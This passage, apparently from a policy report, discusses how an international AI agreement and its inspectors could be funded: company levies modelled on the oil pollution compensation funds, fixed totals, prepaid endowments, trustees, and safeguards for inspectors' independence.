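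The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, already work this way. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member country pay the organisation directly, and governments report the tonnages. The members decide how much money is needed and divide the total by the tonnes received. For AI, each government would have to report its companies' chips or spending, pass a law obliging them to pay, and penalise those that refused.

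Fixing the total first would avoid a weakness of the Adaptation Fund, whose income collapsed with the price of carbon credits. A levy on spending at a constant rate would raise the most money while companies raced and the least once an agreement had slowed them down, when inspectors would still have to be paid. Spending could also fall for other reasons, such as a stock market crash. With a fixed total, the rate would rise as spending fell.

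An agreement funded by company levies would still depend on Washington, because all five of these companies are American. If Congress refused to pass the levy or later repealed it, the agreement would lose nearly all its income, whereas the Multilateral Fund stands to lose 22 per cent. Collecting the money elsewhere would spread the risk. Members could charge every large data centre on their territory, whoever owned it, or the Netherlands could add a charge to the lithography machines that ASML sells to chipmakers. American companies would then pay through higher prices even if their government stayed out. The United States might well retaliate with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over foreign taxes on its technology companies.

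Prepaid contributions would protect the fund from a later change of government. At 4 per cent interest, $1.8 billion deposited at the start would pay out $220 million a year for ten years. Paying out the same amount permanently would require an endowment of $5.5 billion, slightly more than the Multilateral Fund received in 34 years. Donors would have to provide the whole amount at once. The United States would need a single large appropriation, since one Congress cannot force the next to pay. It has never joined the bond scheme for vaccines described in the previous section, which depends on long-term pledges.

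Donors that pay in advance also can't withhold money to make a badly run fund improve. When the Multilateral Fund had a surplus, its donors could argue for a smaller next budget, but a prepaid fund could hold unused money for years. The parties could have a trustee release each year's money only after an outside audit, and return the balance to contributors if the agreement ended. The trustee would need to be beyond the reach of any single donor's courts and sanctions, or a government that changed its mind could freeze the account.

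Companies could prepay more easily than governments. The ten-year deposit of $1.8 billion is less than the five companies together invest in a day, and they could make it without waiting for Congress. Other governments would reasonably ask what the companies expected in return. To protect the inspectors' independence, the agreement would have to deny contributors any seat on the committee, any say over which sites to visit and any right to withdraw the money after an unwelcome finding.
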